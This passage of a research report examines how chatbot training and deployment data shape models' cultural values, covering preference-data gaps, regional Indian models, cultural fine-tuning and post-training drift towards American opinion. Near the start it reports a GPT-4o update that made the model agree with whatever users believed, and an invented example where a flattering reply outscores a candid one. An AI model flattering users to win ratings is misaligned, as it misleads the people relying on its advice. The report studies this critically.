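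In an invented example, a user has decided to stop speaking to their parents over a proposed marriage and asks the chatbot for approval. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the developer's main reward and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total score, the candid reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The result changes because the developer gives users' opinions more weight, even though the users and their opinions stay the same.

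The update made GPT-4o agree more with whatever the user already thought. In a country with many traditional users, such a model could look better adapted to the culture because more of its replies would agree with traditional views. But a user there who asked an open question would still get the old default answer.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was off. The user test in effect measured the same approval that the company had trained the model to win. Cultural faults could go unnoticed in the same way, because a user's approval of a reply is weak evidence that the reply suits the family it affects.

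This is only one episode, and OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Still, it is some evidence that user feedback can matter. A developer can use feedback to shift its model if it wants to, but it is harder to shift the model towards a society's values rather than towards each user's mood.

### What a choice between answers can reveal

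People can only rate replies they have seen. To find out how much this hides about their preferences, Zhang and colleagues compared what people want from a chatbot with what chatbots offer. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four replies to each. The researchers prepared three of the replies. Two took opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. For most prompts, the dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The fourth reply was Llama-3.3-70B's ordinary response.

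The researchers scored each choice 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's scores on each axis. In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but a substantial number fell into each quarter of the map, and this was also true of Americans.

Twenty-one models then answered the same prompts, 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged where their replies stood relative to the balanced one. It had judged the prepared replies correctly 80 to 91 per cent of the time. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely in the quarter that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model received on each axis and found that only 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59 per cent preferred replies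 that were more traditional or more survival-oriented than the models' replies.

This method of counting is generous to the models in treating a person who is more secular than every model as a match. It may also be harsh on them, because the main analysis leaves out every occasion on which someone chose Llama's ordinary reply. A person who chose it on 15 prompts out of 20 would be counted only on the other five. The 59 per cent therefore shows that many people, when they pick a reply with a definite slant, pick one that models rarely write. It is not the share of people who are unhappy with current chatbots.

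Developers can learn from preference data whether raters favour such a reply only if it is among the options. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a model independently, as developers usually do, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional reply and 30 per cent a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. At that rate, only about 150 of 1,000 ratings can show whether raters prefer traditional answers. In the other 850, a devout rater and an atheist choose among the same secular replies, so the developer can learn only about other preferences, such as whether they like a warm tone or a brisk one.

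If each of four independent replies has a chance p of being traditional, the set contains at least one traditional reply with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. For this to equal 0.15, p must be about 0.04. Ordinary chatbot use gives users fewer chances to rate a traditional reply, because they normally see one reply instead of four. If p is still 0.04, only about 40 of 1,000 thumbs ratings would concern a traditional reply.

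Religious users in India and secular users in Denmark might both give a high rating to a secular consolation for the person struggling with a loss, because it is kind. Their ratings would then look alike even if the groups disagreed deeply about God.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask for four replies representing diverse values in a single request. This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15 to 60 per cent and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30 to 53 per cent. About 600 of 1,000 ratings could then show whether raters prefer traditional answers. With independent draws, a developer would need sets of at least 23 replies to reach the same coverage, which is too many to expect a rater to read. More randomness in the choice of words did not reliably help either, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

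They also tested whether the missing replies affect training. They had GPT-4o relabel PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,500 people that was built to capture diverse preferences, as if every rater always preferred one kind of reply, such as the more traditional one. They then adapted two Llama models to those preferences in four ways, ranging from showing a model ten examples to full reinforcement learning. With PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, the adapted models barely differed from the unadapted ones. With replies written to be diverse, the versions that had undergone further training beat the unadapted models in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

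That result is a serious problem for the idea that ordinary use will correct a model. The simulated raters were as consistent as raters can be, and they still could not shift the model when the replies they chose between were too similar. Real users in Lagos would be less consistent. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, which makes the exact percentages less certain but keeps the comparison between the two kinds of reply fair. The Llama models are also much weaker than the systems of late 2026, but newer models would avoid the problem only if their ordinary replies were more varied in their values, and being more capable does not by itself make their replies more varied.

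Developers may learn more from users who write in other languages. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way as in English but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies. A person who writes to a chatbot in Hindi may therefore see, and be able to reward, answers that an Indian writing in English seldom sees. This makes ChatGPT's growth in languages other than English valuable beyond the number of users it adds. But little of the existing preference data is in those languages: only 1 per cent of the comparisons in PRISM, and none in an earlier collection from Anthropic.

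To fill the gap, Zhang and colleagues built and released Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary one. They also explained their choice in writing for 44 per cent of the comparisons, so a developer can tell whether someone disliked a reply's advice or its length. At least ten people rated replies to each of 2,582 prompts, which lets developers see where people disagree about the same question.

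Community Alignment shows that foreign preferences can be learned, but its data came from hired raters rather than users of a deployed product. The researchers paid the raters between 28 and 90 dollars an hour and checked their work. A developer could copy part of the design by occasionally showing users two or more replies that differ in their values. Users who wanted a quick answer might find this tiresome, and those who bothered to choose would again be a self-selected group.

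Developers can also get round the problem by asking people directly. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how, in December 2025, an AI interviewer talked with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears for the technology. In an interview, people can name something that no chatbot has offered them. An interviewer could also ask how they would want advice on a marriage or an ageing parent. This method would still reach only people who already use Claude, and the developer would have to decide in advance that these questions are worth asking.

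### How models change what users write

Even perfect records of what users write would not show what people in their societies would have written without the model. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested whether a model changes what people write in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 118 people from India and the United States to write short texts on subjects such as a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, as well as a message asking a boss for leave. Some wrote without AI, and others saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

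The assistant's suggestions leaned towards American life, such as pizza for a favourite food and Christmas for a favourite festival. Indian participants accepted about 25 per cent of the suggestions, compared with 19 per cent for Americans, but had to alter them more often, so they saved less time. Their writing also became more like the Americans'. Even when Indians wrote about their own food and festivals, those who had the assistant's help described them more as an outsider would, with fewer culturally specific details.

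Indians accepted more of the suggestions than Americans did, so a developer that treated acceptance as feedback would conclude that Indian users were satisfied. The text they produced would look like authentic Indian writing, and some of it would end up on the web, where developers collect material for pretraining. A later model trained on that text could learn that Indians write rather like Americans.

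The experiment was small, and the participants wrote only briefly with one assistant. It shows that suggestions can change a text while someone is writing it, but not that they change the writer's beliefs or how that person writes a year later. The change in the text is still a problem for deployment data, because developers collect the text.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how such effects could build up. A model learns beliefs from people, repeats them to a very large audience, and then learns again from what that audience writes, so common views become more common with each round. In the paper's mathematical model, people and an AI system learn from one another, and if they trust each other enough, the whole group can become confident of a single view, even a false one. Diversity also fell over time in simulations where language models played the users.

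Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were and checked whether that variety changed abruptly when OpenAI released new versions. They found sudden, lasting drops. This fits the hypothesis, but different people may have come to the site after a new version, or the same people may have brought different tasks. The study also measured the variety of ideas in general, not values, and it does not show that models had learned from these users and passed the result back to them.

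If the hypothesis is right, developers face a trade-off in when to correct their models. Records from a society where few people use chatbots are less influenced by the models, but they come from a narrow group of early users. By the time the aunts and grandparents start using chatbots, many of them will have read a lot of AI-written advice. A developer can reduce the problem by collecting text, interviews and ratings before its product becomes part of daily life, though this is closer to what regional builders do than to learning from deployment.

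### What a direct test would look like

The most convincing evidence would be a comparison of the same model before and after training on another country's deployment data. A developer could train one copy of a model on, say, 100,000 conversations from India and another, using the same method, on 100,000 from the United States. It would then give both copies new dilemmas that don't name a country, and ask Indian users what advice they would want. The American copy is necessary because further training of any kind can shift a model's answers. If the Indian copy moved closer than the American copy to the advice Indians wanted, and did so on subjects missing from its training conversations, the deployment data would have corrected some of the model's cultural narrowness.

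The studies above cover parts of this test. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after training, but they used simulated preferences. OpenAI used real ratings from a worldwide product in its update, but did not separate the update's effects by country. Meta is well placed to run the full test because it plans to train on Europeans' conversations and could compare its models' advice to Italians or Poles before and after that training.

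Outside researchers could hardly do this for developers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on real use. The company ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic collected the data for them and gave them aggregate results, which are enough to study what people in Kenya ask about but not to train a model on their conversations.

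## Whether training on local data changes a model's values

Outside researchers cannot train a model on another country's chat records, but they have trained models on survey answers, social media posts, descriptions of etiquette and text in local languages. These experiments are the best evidence on whether a developer with the right deployment data could use it to change a model's advice. They also test the regional builders' belief that a society can correct cultural narrowness by training its own model.

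### What the training data contain

Researchers in image recognition met a similar problem earlier. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues found that two widely used collections of photographs came mostly from North America and Europe. A program trained on one of them recognised bridegrooms in Pakistan and Ethiopia less reliably than bridegrooms in Australia and the United States. For *The Dollar Street Dataset* (2022), Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues assembled 38,479 pictures of household items from homes around the world, and training on them made programs better at recognising items in poorer homes. People in different countries agree that a photograph of a stove shows a stove, but people disagree about whether to marry a match they feel nothing for, so a model has to learn more than what weddings in Hyderabad look like.

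In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the research group of the AI company Cohere, examined the data behind language models. They used one of the company's models to tag 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets by subject, task, language, place and whether they had any cultural content. Cultural content could be a fact about a culture, a description of how people treat each other, a preference, a stereotype, or just a mention of a local food, holiday or name.

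| Kind of data | Dataset | Samples tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Instructions with example answers | Dolci Instruct | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| Reasoning problems | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Real conversations with chatbots | ShareLM | 2,910,000 | 23.9% |

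Sahu and colleagues call this pattern a funnel, but the share of samples with cultural content does not fall at every stage. It is higher in preference data than in instruction data, because mathematics makes up 42 per cent of the tagged instruction data and only 4 per cent of the preference data. Among samples on the humanities and arts, the share does fall, from 88 per cent of web text to 49 per cent of instructions and 36 per cent of preference data. The reasoning problems contain almost no culture because nearly nine tenths of them are mathematics.

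How the researchers sampled and tagged the data also affects the totals. They took 100,000 English documents from the web text and 10,000 in each other language, so English makes up only about an eighth of the sample. They left code and tool use out of the instruction data, which makes the cultural share of that data look higher than it is. They also tagged whole documents from the web but only the prompts in later stages, and a long web page has many more chances to mention a festival than a one-line request does.

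Because the tagger reads only prompts, it can miss values taught by the answers. Suppose a training example asks whether to accept a match that one's parents have found, and names no country. The tagger might find no culture in the question, while the example answer, "it is your life", teaches the model an American view of marriage. The tagger can also mark a prompt as cultural when it has little to do with values. It marked about 95 per cent of translation tasks as cultural, including a request to put a line about a knight and a "crescent king" into Brazilian Portuguese. Even people found the tags hard to apply. Agreement between three human annotators on English samples was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shares therefore measure how often culture comes up, mostly as facts and passing mentions.

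The difference between 65 per cent and 0.8 per cent is too large for these problems to explain. Much of post-training now teaches models subjects in which culture seldom matters. Real conversations contain about twice as much cultural material as the instruction data, so adding them to post-training would probably raise its cultural content. However, the ShareLM conversations came from users who volunteered them, and a mention of a wedding is not evidence of what the user thinks about marriage.

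A place's appearance in the data also isn't evidence that the data contains its people's views. India was the most frequent location in both the web text and the instruction data, apparently in part because the sample drew equally on many languages and India has a lot of them. Only one African and one South American location were among the 50 most frequent in the web text.

### Selecting and labelling cultural data

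If post-training data contains little cultural content, a developer could add more. Sahu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. They translated 50,000 English prompts from the instruction data into 66 other languages, producing about 3.1 million samples.

In one experiment, Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, was trained further on only the 15 per cent of samples with cultural content. The main test was NormAd, which describes a social situation and asks whether someone's behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The model's accuracy rose only from 70.8 to 71.0 per cent. Its scores fell by 5 points in mathematics and by 0.8 points on knowledge of everyday life in different countries.

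In the other experiment they kept all the data and added labels. They started from the unfinished base version of the model and attached each sample's labels to both the prompt and the answer. For half the samples they removed the labels from the prompt, so the model had to learn to write them itself before answering. The labelled version scored 73.4 per cent on NormAd, 8 points more than a version trained on the same data without labels. It also did 6 points better on a test of stereotypes, lost 1 point on everyday knowledge and lost nothing in mathematics.

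The contrast between 0.2 and 8 points exaggerates the advantage of labels, because the two experiments started from different models. The final NormAd scores, 71.0 and 73.4, are much closer. The tagger's instructions also included sample questions from NormAd and the stereotype test, the two tests where labels helped most, so the labels may suit those tests especially well.

Still, the score rose even though labelling added no new cultural material. The model probably already had some of the relevant knowledge, and writing "social behaviour, India" before its answer helped it apply that knowledge. Labels are therefore useful for a model that has learned about Indian etiquette but doesn't apply it. They can't supply an Indian view of arranged marriage that is missing from the data, which began as English prompts.

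### Six Indian models

Agarwal and colleagues ran the most thorough test of regional training and found that models built for India were no closer to Indian values than global models. They compared six Indian models (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six global ones, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Two of their tests covered values and two covered everyday practices.

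The distance between India and the United States on the Inglehart–Welzel map served as a yardstick. With ordinary prompts, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was, so the average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of these models. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 per cent closer to India, mainly because it moved them closer to the United States, which lies in the same direction. Under some prompts, Sarvam-M came nearer to India than the United States is, but Mistral 3.1, the general model it started from, was nearer still.

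The second test used 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Agarwal and colleagues computed how far each model tilted towards one country, as a fraction of the largest tilt possible on that question:

tilt = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) / (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans)

A tilt of +1 means full agreement with Indians, and −1 means full agreement with Americans. If a model's similarity is 0.40 to Indians and 0.49 to Americans, on a question where the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.59, its tilt is (0.40 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.59), or −0.22. Sarvam-M's average tilt was also −0.22, which was further towards Americans than its parent model's. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30 per cent of Indians said "very good" and 17 per cent said "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent.

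Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned towards American opinion, while the other three Indian models scored near zero. A model could score near zero because it is balanced or because its answers hardly depend on the question. Two of the three, Airavata and Gajendra, performed close to chance on questions about etiquette.

The tests of practices let researchers compare models before and after regional training. The table gives accuracy on 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian culture, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

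| General model | Indian model built from it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Gajendra-7B | 57% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | Airavata-7B | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma-7B | Aryabhatta-8B | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | Sarvam-M-24B | 81% | 79% |

On Indian situations from NormAd, Sarvam-M scored 35 per cent, about the level of guessing, while its parent, Mistral, scored 61 per cent. In one example, Emily passes the salt at a friend's house in India using only her left hand. Mistral correctly answered that this was unacceptable, but Sarvam-M answered that it was fine.

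Some of the apparent loss of cultural knowledge may be a loss of skill at answering tests. Developers of Indian models often start from a version of the general model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the finished models with the version that has. They also counted invalid replies as wrong. Weaker test-taking skill cannot fully explain Sarvam-M's loss, because its accuracy on American situations rose by 4 points.

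To see whether the results mattered in use, they repeated Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha's writing experiment with 115 Indians. Some participants wrote alone, while others had suggestions from GPT-4o, from Sarvam-M, or from a Sarvam-M that had been told its user was Indian. Without that information, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for food and public figures were not Indian. It usually suggested Diwali as a festival, but when one participant chose India's Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue. When told that the user was Indian, it always suggested something Indian first, then described it in phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Texts written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o (0.575 against 0.559 on a similarity scale).

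The Indian models have between 7 and 24 billion parameters, and several started from Llama 2 or the first Gemma, which were weak and old by late 2026. A poor result from Airavata is therefore weak evidence of what the same training would do to a leading model. The study is better evidence about the training method. Lightly fine-tuning a foreign model on translated instructions did not make its values Indian, and often reduced its knowledge of India. Krutrim-2 is the only partial test of a different method, since its Indian developer seems to have pretrained it from scratch. It also leaned towards American opinion, but a model pretrained in India can still learn mostly from foreign text.

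### Training on surveys and described situations

Other researchers have chosen their data with culture in mind, and they report more success. *CultureLLM* (2024) takes a sample of questions from the World Values Survey, together with the answers typical of each culture. It rewords the questions, keeps the answers, and trains a separate model for each culture, such as one for Arabic speakers and another for Turkish speakers. These models became better at detecting offensive language, a task that was not part of the survey. If that reflects a better grasp of those cultures' values, training on survey answers can change how a model behaves on other tasks.

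In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked this using the same framework with newer models and ten cultures. They trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA can learn a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, whose product is added to the original. That means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A developer can keep a separate set of additional weights for each culture and switch between them.

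Adilazuarda and colleagues tested the add-ons on more than 68,000 texts that people had marked as offensive or not. Training on the survey alone barely changed the score of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version, which stayed near 30 out of 100, but it cut the share of invalid replies from 21 to 11 per cent. An untuned base version of Llama improved by about 3 points, which the researchers attribute to better instruction-following rather than to an understanding of values.

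They also tested whether each culture's own add-on scored highest on that culture's texts. For each culture, they divided its own add-on's score by the best score any add-on reached on the same texts, then averaged the results. An average of 1 would mean that every culture's own add-on was the best. If the Korean add-on scored 38 on Korean texts and the best add-on, the Greek one, scored 40, Korea would contribute 0.95. With survey data alone, Llama's average was 0.76, so cultures often did better with another culture's add-on.

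Adding NormAd's descriptions of social situations to the survey data raised that average to 0.89 and the score for detecting offensive texts from about 30 to 41. A NormAd example describes a gathering, what a guest did there and whether people found it acceptable, which is closer to what a model has to judge in use than a survey finding that people value respect for elders. However, only Llama improved this much. Adding the same material raised Gemma's score by less than a point and slightly lowered Qwen's.

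The mixture of training data also affected Llama's score on a broad factual test. It scored 45 before training, 43 after training on the survey, and 50 after training on the survey and NormAd together. After training on NormAd alone it scored 20, probably because it no longer followed the test's instructions. Training a model only on local etiquette could therefore make it worse at other tasks.

Two other projects used data that resemble conversation. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) trained models on role-played conversations built around social norms, and found that their values then fitted the target cultures better. To test this, each model answered 44 World Values Survey questions in the role of a described respondent, so the result does not show whether the models' advice changed. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,000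 descriptions of cultural behaviour from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit, including differing views of the same custom. A model trained on these descriptions did better on two cultural tasks without having seen examples of either. *CultureBank* is the nearest of these sources to deployment data, because it draws on what people chose to write online. Such posts tend to come from people who have noticed a difference between cultures, such as a traveller wondering how to approach strangers in America. People have less reason to post about customs they take for granted, such as arranged marriage in a family that has always practised it.

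### A gain for one group and a loss for another

In a study from September 2026, training carried over to a subject that the researchers had deliberately left out. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, told three models to answer as 63 kinds of people, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each model had to say, from 1 to 10, how important God was in that person's life. The researchers measured the gap between a model's answers and real ones with the Wasserstein distance:

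distance = (1/9) × Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed from k = 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model. The distance depends on how far off an answer is. If everyone answers 10, a model that always says 9 is 0.11 away and a model that always says 5 is 0.56 away. The Jensen–Shannon distance would be 1 in both cases.

Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, fitted Americans worst. On the question about God, it chose 5 for the middle-aged American man 90 per cent of the time, while 37 per cent of such men had chosen 10. Czolgowski and Iyasele took the five groups with the worst fit, all American, and used LoRA to train Bielik on their most common answers to 236 questions about politics, the economy and family, leaving out every question on religion. Training used 1,180 examples and took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor.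 Afterwards, the distance between Bielik's answers and the groups' answers on the question about God was 16.8 per cent smaller on average, and the fit had improved for all five groups.

This is good evidence that training on some values can shift a model's answers about others, at least when the model is told whom to speak for. But the improvement is modest, since a distance of 0.36 would fall only to about 0.30. Training on the most common answer also gives a model no information about how much people within a group disagree. And the fit worsened for people the training had not targeted. After training, the five groups that Bielik fitted worst were all elderly Chinese, though before it had fitted Chinese respondents better than Slovaks or Americans. The training seems to have changed the model's answers for people in general more than it improved the model's ability to distinguish Americans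 from Chinese.

The experiment covers a single question, and the effects could differ on another. A change that helps one group and hurts another would still be a serious problem for a company with a single worldwide model. Engineers who checked only whether Indian users had become better off would not notice that Nigerians had become worse off.

### What carries over between Arab countries

Small countries could benefit from data collected in larger ones if training for one society also helped its neighbours. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using about 3,200 statements on food, family, weddings and other customs in 13 Arab countries. The researchers gave each model twelve examples from one country and tested it on the others. They either put the examples in the prompt or trained the model on them,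 using a method that raises the probability of the examples relative to the model's own attempts.

With that training, Gemma-2 gained 23 points on average on multiple-choice questions and Qwen2.5 gained 18. Two models built for Arabic, ALLaM and SILMA, started much higher, at around 70 per cent, and gained about 1 point or less. When the models had to complete a statement, the same training raised or lowered accuracy by about 1 point at most. Putting examples in the prompt raised accuracy on that task by 1 to 4 points, but lowered ALLaM's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 15 points.

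Gemma-2 gained 23 points from twelve examples, which seems too large a gain to come from cultural knowledge alone. It began at 35 per cent on questions with three options, barely above guessing, so it may mostly have learned how to take the test. Examples from Indonesia and the United States also worked as well as Arab ones on multiple-choice questions, or better. Almheiri and colleagues see this as a sign that cultural common sense transfers widely. But if American examples help a model with questions about Jordanian weddings, it is at least as likely that they teach the model to use what it already knows. The study also measured knowledge of customs rather than values.

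### Why language skill does not bring cultural fit

Better Hindi or Arabic is progress towards serving Indians or Arabs, as developers often assume, but a model can become more skilled in a language without fitting its speakers' values any better. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, measured both skill and fit in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying people about a topic and to write down the replies. They measured fit by comparing the share of replies in favour with the share in real surveys, then compared it with the model's scores on language tests.

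Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched the speakers' values more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. Their match got worse with language skill in Dutch and had no clear relationship to it in Danish or Portuguese. In the final version of the paper, Rystrøm and colleagues added a third family, OLMo, and again found no consistent pattern. They suggest that language skill may help up to a point, since a model has to understand a question about abortion in Danish before it can answer as Danes do, but that other things matter more after that.

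The consistency of a model's answers predicted their fit with real opinion better than its language skill did. Even the best fit was a correlation of only about 0.4. Five of the six models tested in detail were closer to American than to Dutch values when writing in Dutch, but none was closer to American than to local values when writing in Portuguese. The four languages studied are all European in origin and most of the countries compared have similar values, so the study could miss larger gaps elsewhere.

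Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) looked at many more countries in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, in the languages used for each country's survey, whether acts such as divorce, bribery and the death penalty can be justified. The answers varied considerably with the language but matched the surveys best for English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between Western and other countries were smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. They tested only one model, but the result agrees with the earlier findings on questions in Chinese and Russian.

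The training data help explain the gap. A language test has right answers, and a model can learn them from translated text, which is fluent but still foreign in outlook. Many languages are also spoken in several societies. Sahu and colleagues found that 32 per cent of the cultural content in their Spanish web text concerned Spain and only 13 per cent concerned Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Adding languages to a dataset made it cover more places, but the share of cultural content soon stopped rising.

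For everyday facts, language skill matters more. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with questions such as when people in a region usually eat dinner. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 60 per cent of short questions about Ireland correctly in English but only 41 per cent in Irish, so some of its errors in Irish evidently came from poor command of the language rather than missing facts. A team that combined general models with regional ones reached 55 per cent in Irish, and 79 per cent in Singapore's Tamil, compared with 65 for GPT-4.1. Averaged over all languages, though, that team scored below plain GPT-4.1, which was level with the best system in the competition. Regional models can therefore help most where a general model's command of the language is poor, at least with facts such as dinner times and snacks.

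Gains on multiple-choice tests also deserve caution, because people who ask a chatbot for advice don't give it options to choose from. In the competition, GPT-4.1 chose the right option about 93 per cent of the time but produced the right short answer only about 60 per cent of the time, on overlapping sets of countries.

### Which local data are worth collecting

Descriptions of situations that include a local judgement seem to be the most useful training material. They improved Llama's behaviour on a task outside the survey, while survey answers alone helped little. The evidence is thin, because two other models hardly benefited, but there is good reason to expect the benefit to be real, since a model that gives advice has to apply values to particular cases. Translated instructions are the least useful material, and text selected only because it mentions a culture is little better. Native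 text may be valuable for pretraining, but these studies did not compare a model pretrained mostly on native text with an otherwise identical one pretrained on translations. Native text would also bring problems, including state media where governments control the press.

Some deployment data is therefore more promising than the rest. A user who corrects a chatbot's advice about a match describes a situation and gives a local view of it, so her message resembles a NormAd example more than a survey answer. A developer would have to find such exchanges among the requests for code and translations, and have people from her society check that others share her view.

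Most of the successes came from post-training, which a university can afford. Post-training can also use preference data, but in Zhang and colleagues' study, simulated raters' choices changed a model's values only when the replies they chose between expressed different values. Local training also helps little if the model already knows a custom but a safety rule stops it from saying so.

Computing is a smaller part of the cost than paying people to write and check examples, keeping enough general material in the mixture to protect the model's other abilities, and testing groups that the training did not target. Separate add-ons for each culture would prevent Indian training from changing the answers that Chinese users get. But the system would have to choose an add-on for each person, with the same risk of caricature as cultural prompting. For example, a woman in Hyderabad who wants help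 refusing a marriage match could get advice that favors her relatives' wishes because of where she lives.

No study in this report measured whether local training changes open-ended advice on such a question. The training experiments tested survey answers, multiple-choice questions, short completions and labels for offensive texts. In the one study that observed people using a regional model, the model suggested pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey to Indians.

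## How safety training carries home-country values abroad

Post-training can bring a model closer to American opinion even if its developer never intended that. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared four chat models with their base models, which had learned only to predict text. Using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, they measured how much closer each model's answers were to American opinion than to opinion elsewhere. The table gives the results for Llama 2, in percentage points of similarity.

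| Country compared with the United States | Base model's lean towards the US | Chat version's lean towards the US |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model was closer to Nigerians than to Americans, and post-training reversed this. The other chat models shifted in the same direction, while their positions relative to Germany, Australia and Brazil changed little. Post-training also improved some models' understanding of American English more than their understanding of Indian or Nigerian English. On a word-guessing task, the accuracy gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.

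The shifts in opinion are small, and Ryan and colleagues compared models that others had released instead of training their own, so they could not tell which part of post-training caused the shifts. Three of the four chat models had learned from GPT-4's judgements of replies rather than people's, which weakens the obvious explanation that American raters were the cause.

### From a few judgements to everyone's answers

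Later work points to the example answers that developers use early in post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models and tracked their stances on subjects such as immigration and abortion during training. The example answers changed these stances quickly. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of AI-generated instructions and answers, the same model became more supportive of immigration.

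Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made the models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. If so, developers who hope to learn from deployment have a problem, because training a new model to imitate the replies in users' conversations teaches it the old model's stance. A conversation from Lagos contains a Nigerian's messages, but the replies come from an American model.

Preference data changed the models less. In two popular datasets, the preferred and rejected replies expressed similar values and differed mostly in style. The researchers then generated pairs of replies that took opposite sides. One common training method strongly reinforced the preferred side where the model already leaned that way, while another barely changed the model's stance. So a developer with excellent preference data from India could still see little change because of the algorithm it uses.

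AI judges can pass values from one model to another without any human rater. Two of Ryan and colleagues' chat models learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset that contains GPT-4's ratings. A company in Seoul that used this dataset would train its model to give the kinds of replies GPT-4 rated highly, even if all its staff were Korean. Haslett and colleagues note that OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training on output from OpenAI's models, which would have a similar effect.

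A reward model's bias does not always reach the chatbot trained with it, though. Ryan and colleagues used a reward model to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. The resulting ranking of countries correlated closely (0.93) with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the chatbot trained with that reward model still ranked countries much as its base model did, probably because such questions seldom came up in training.

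Where a judge does have influence, training can turn a slight preference into a near-certain answer. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split between two replies about an arranged match, the Bradley–Terry model makes the reward for the majority's reply higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Training usually weighs this reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the result in theory:

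chance of a reply after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × reward)

β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With the same level of disagreement among raters, a model that first gave both replies equally often would give the majority's reply 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, 88 per cent at β = 5 and 98 per cent at β = 10.

Dierking and colleagues also tested how such pressure affects a model's ability to adapt. They trained three models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, such as individualism over collectivism, and kept all questions about work and family out of the training data. The models soon favoured the trained side on those subjects too. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. Mostly they could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the requested view, and they seldom refused.

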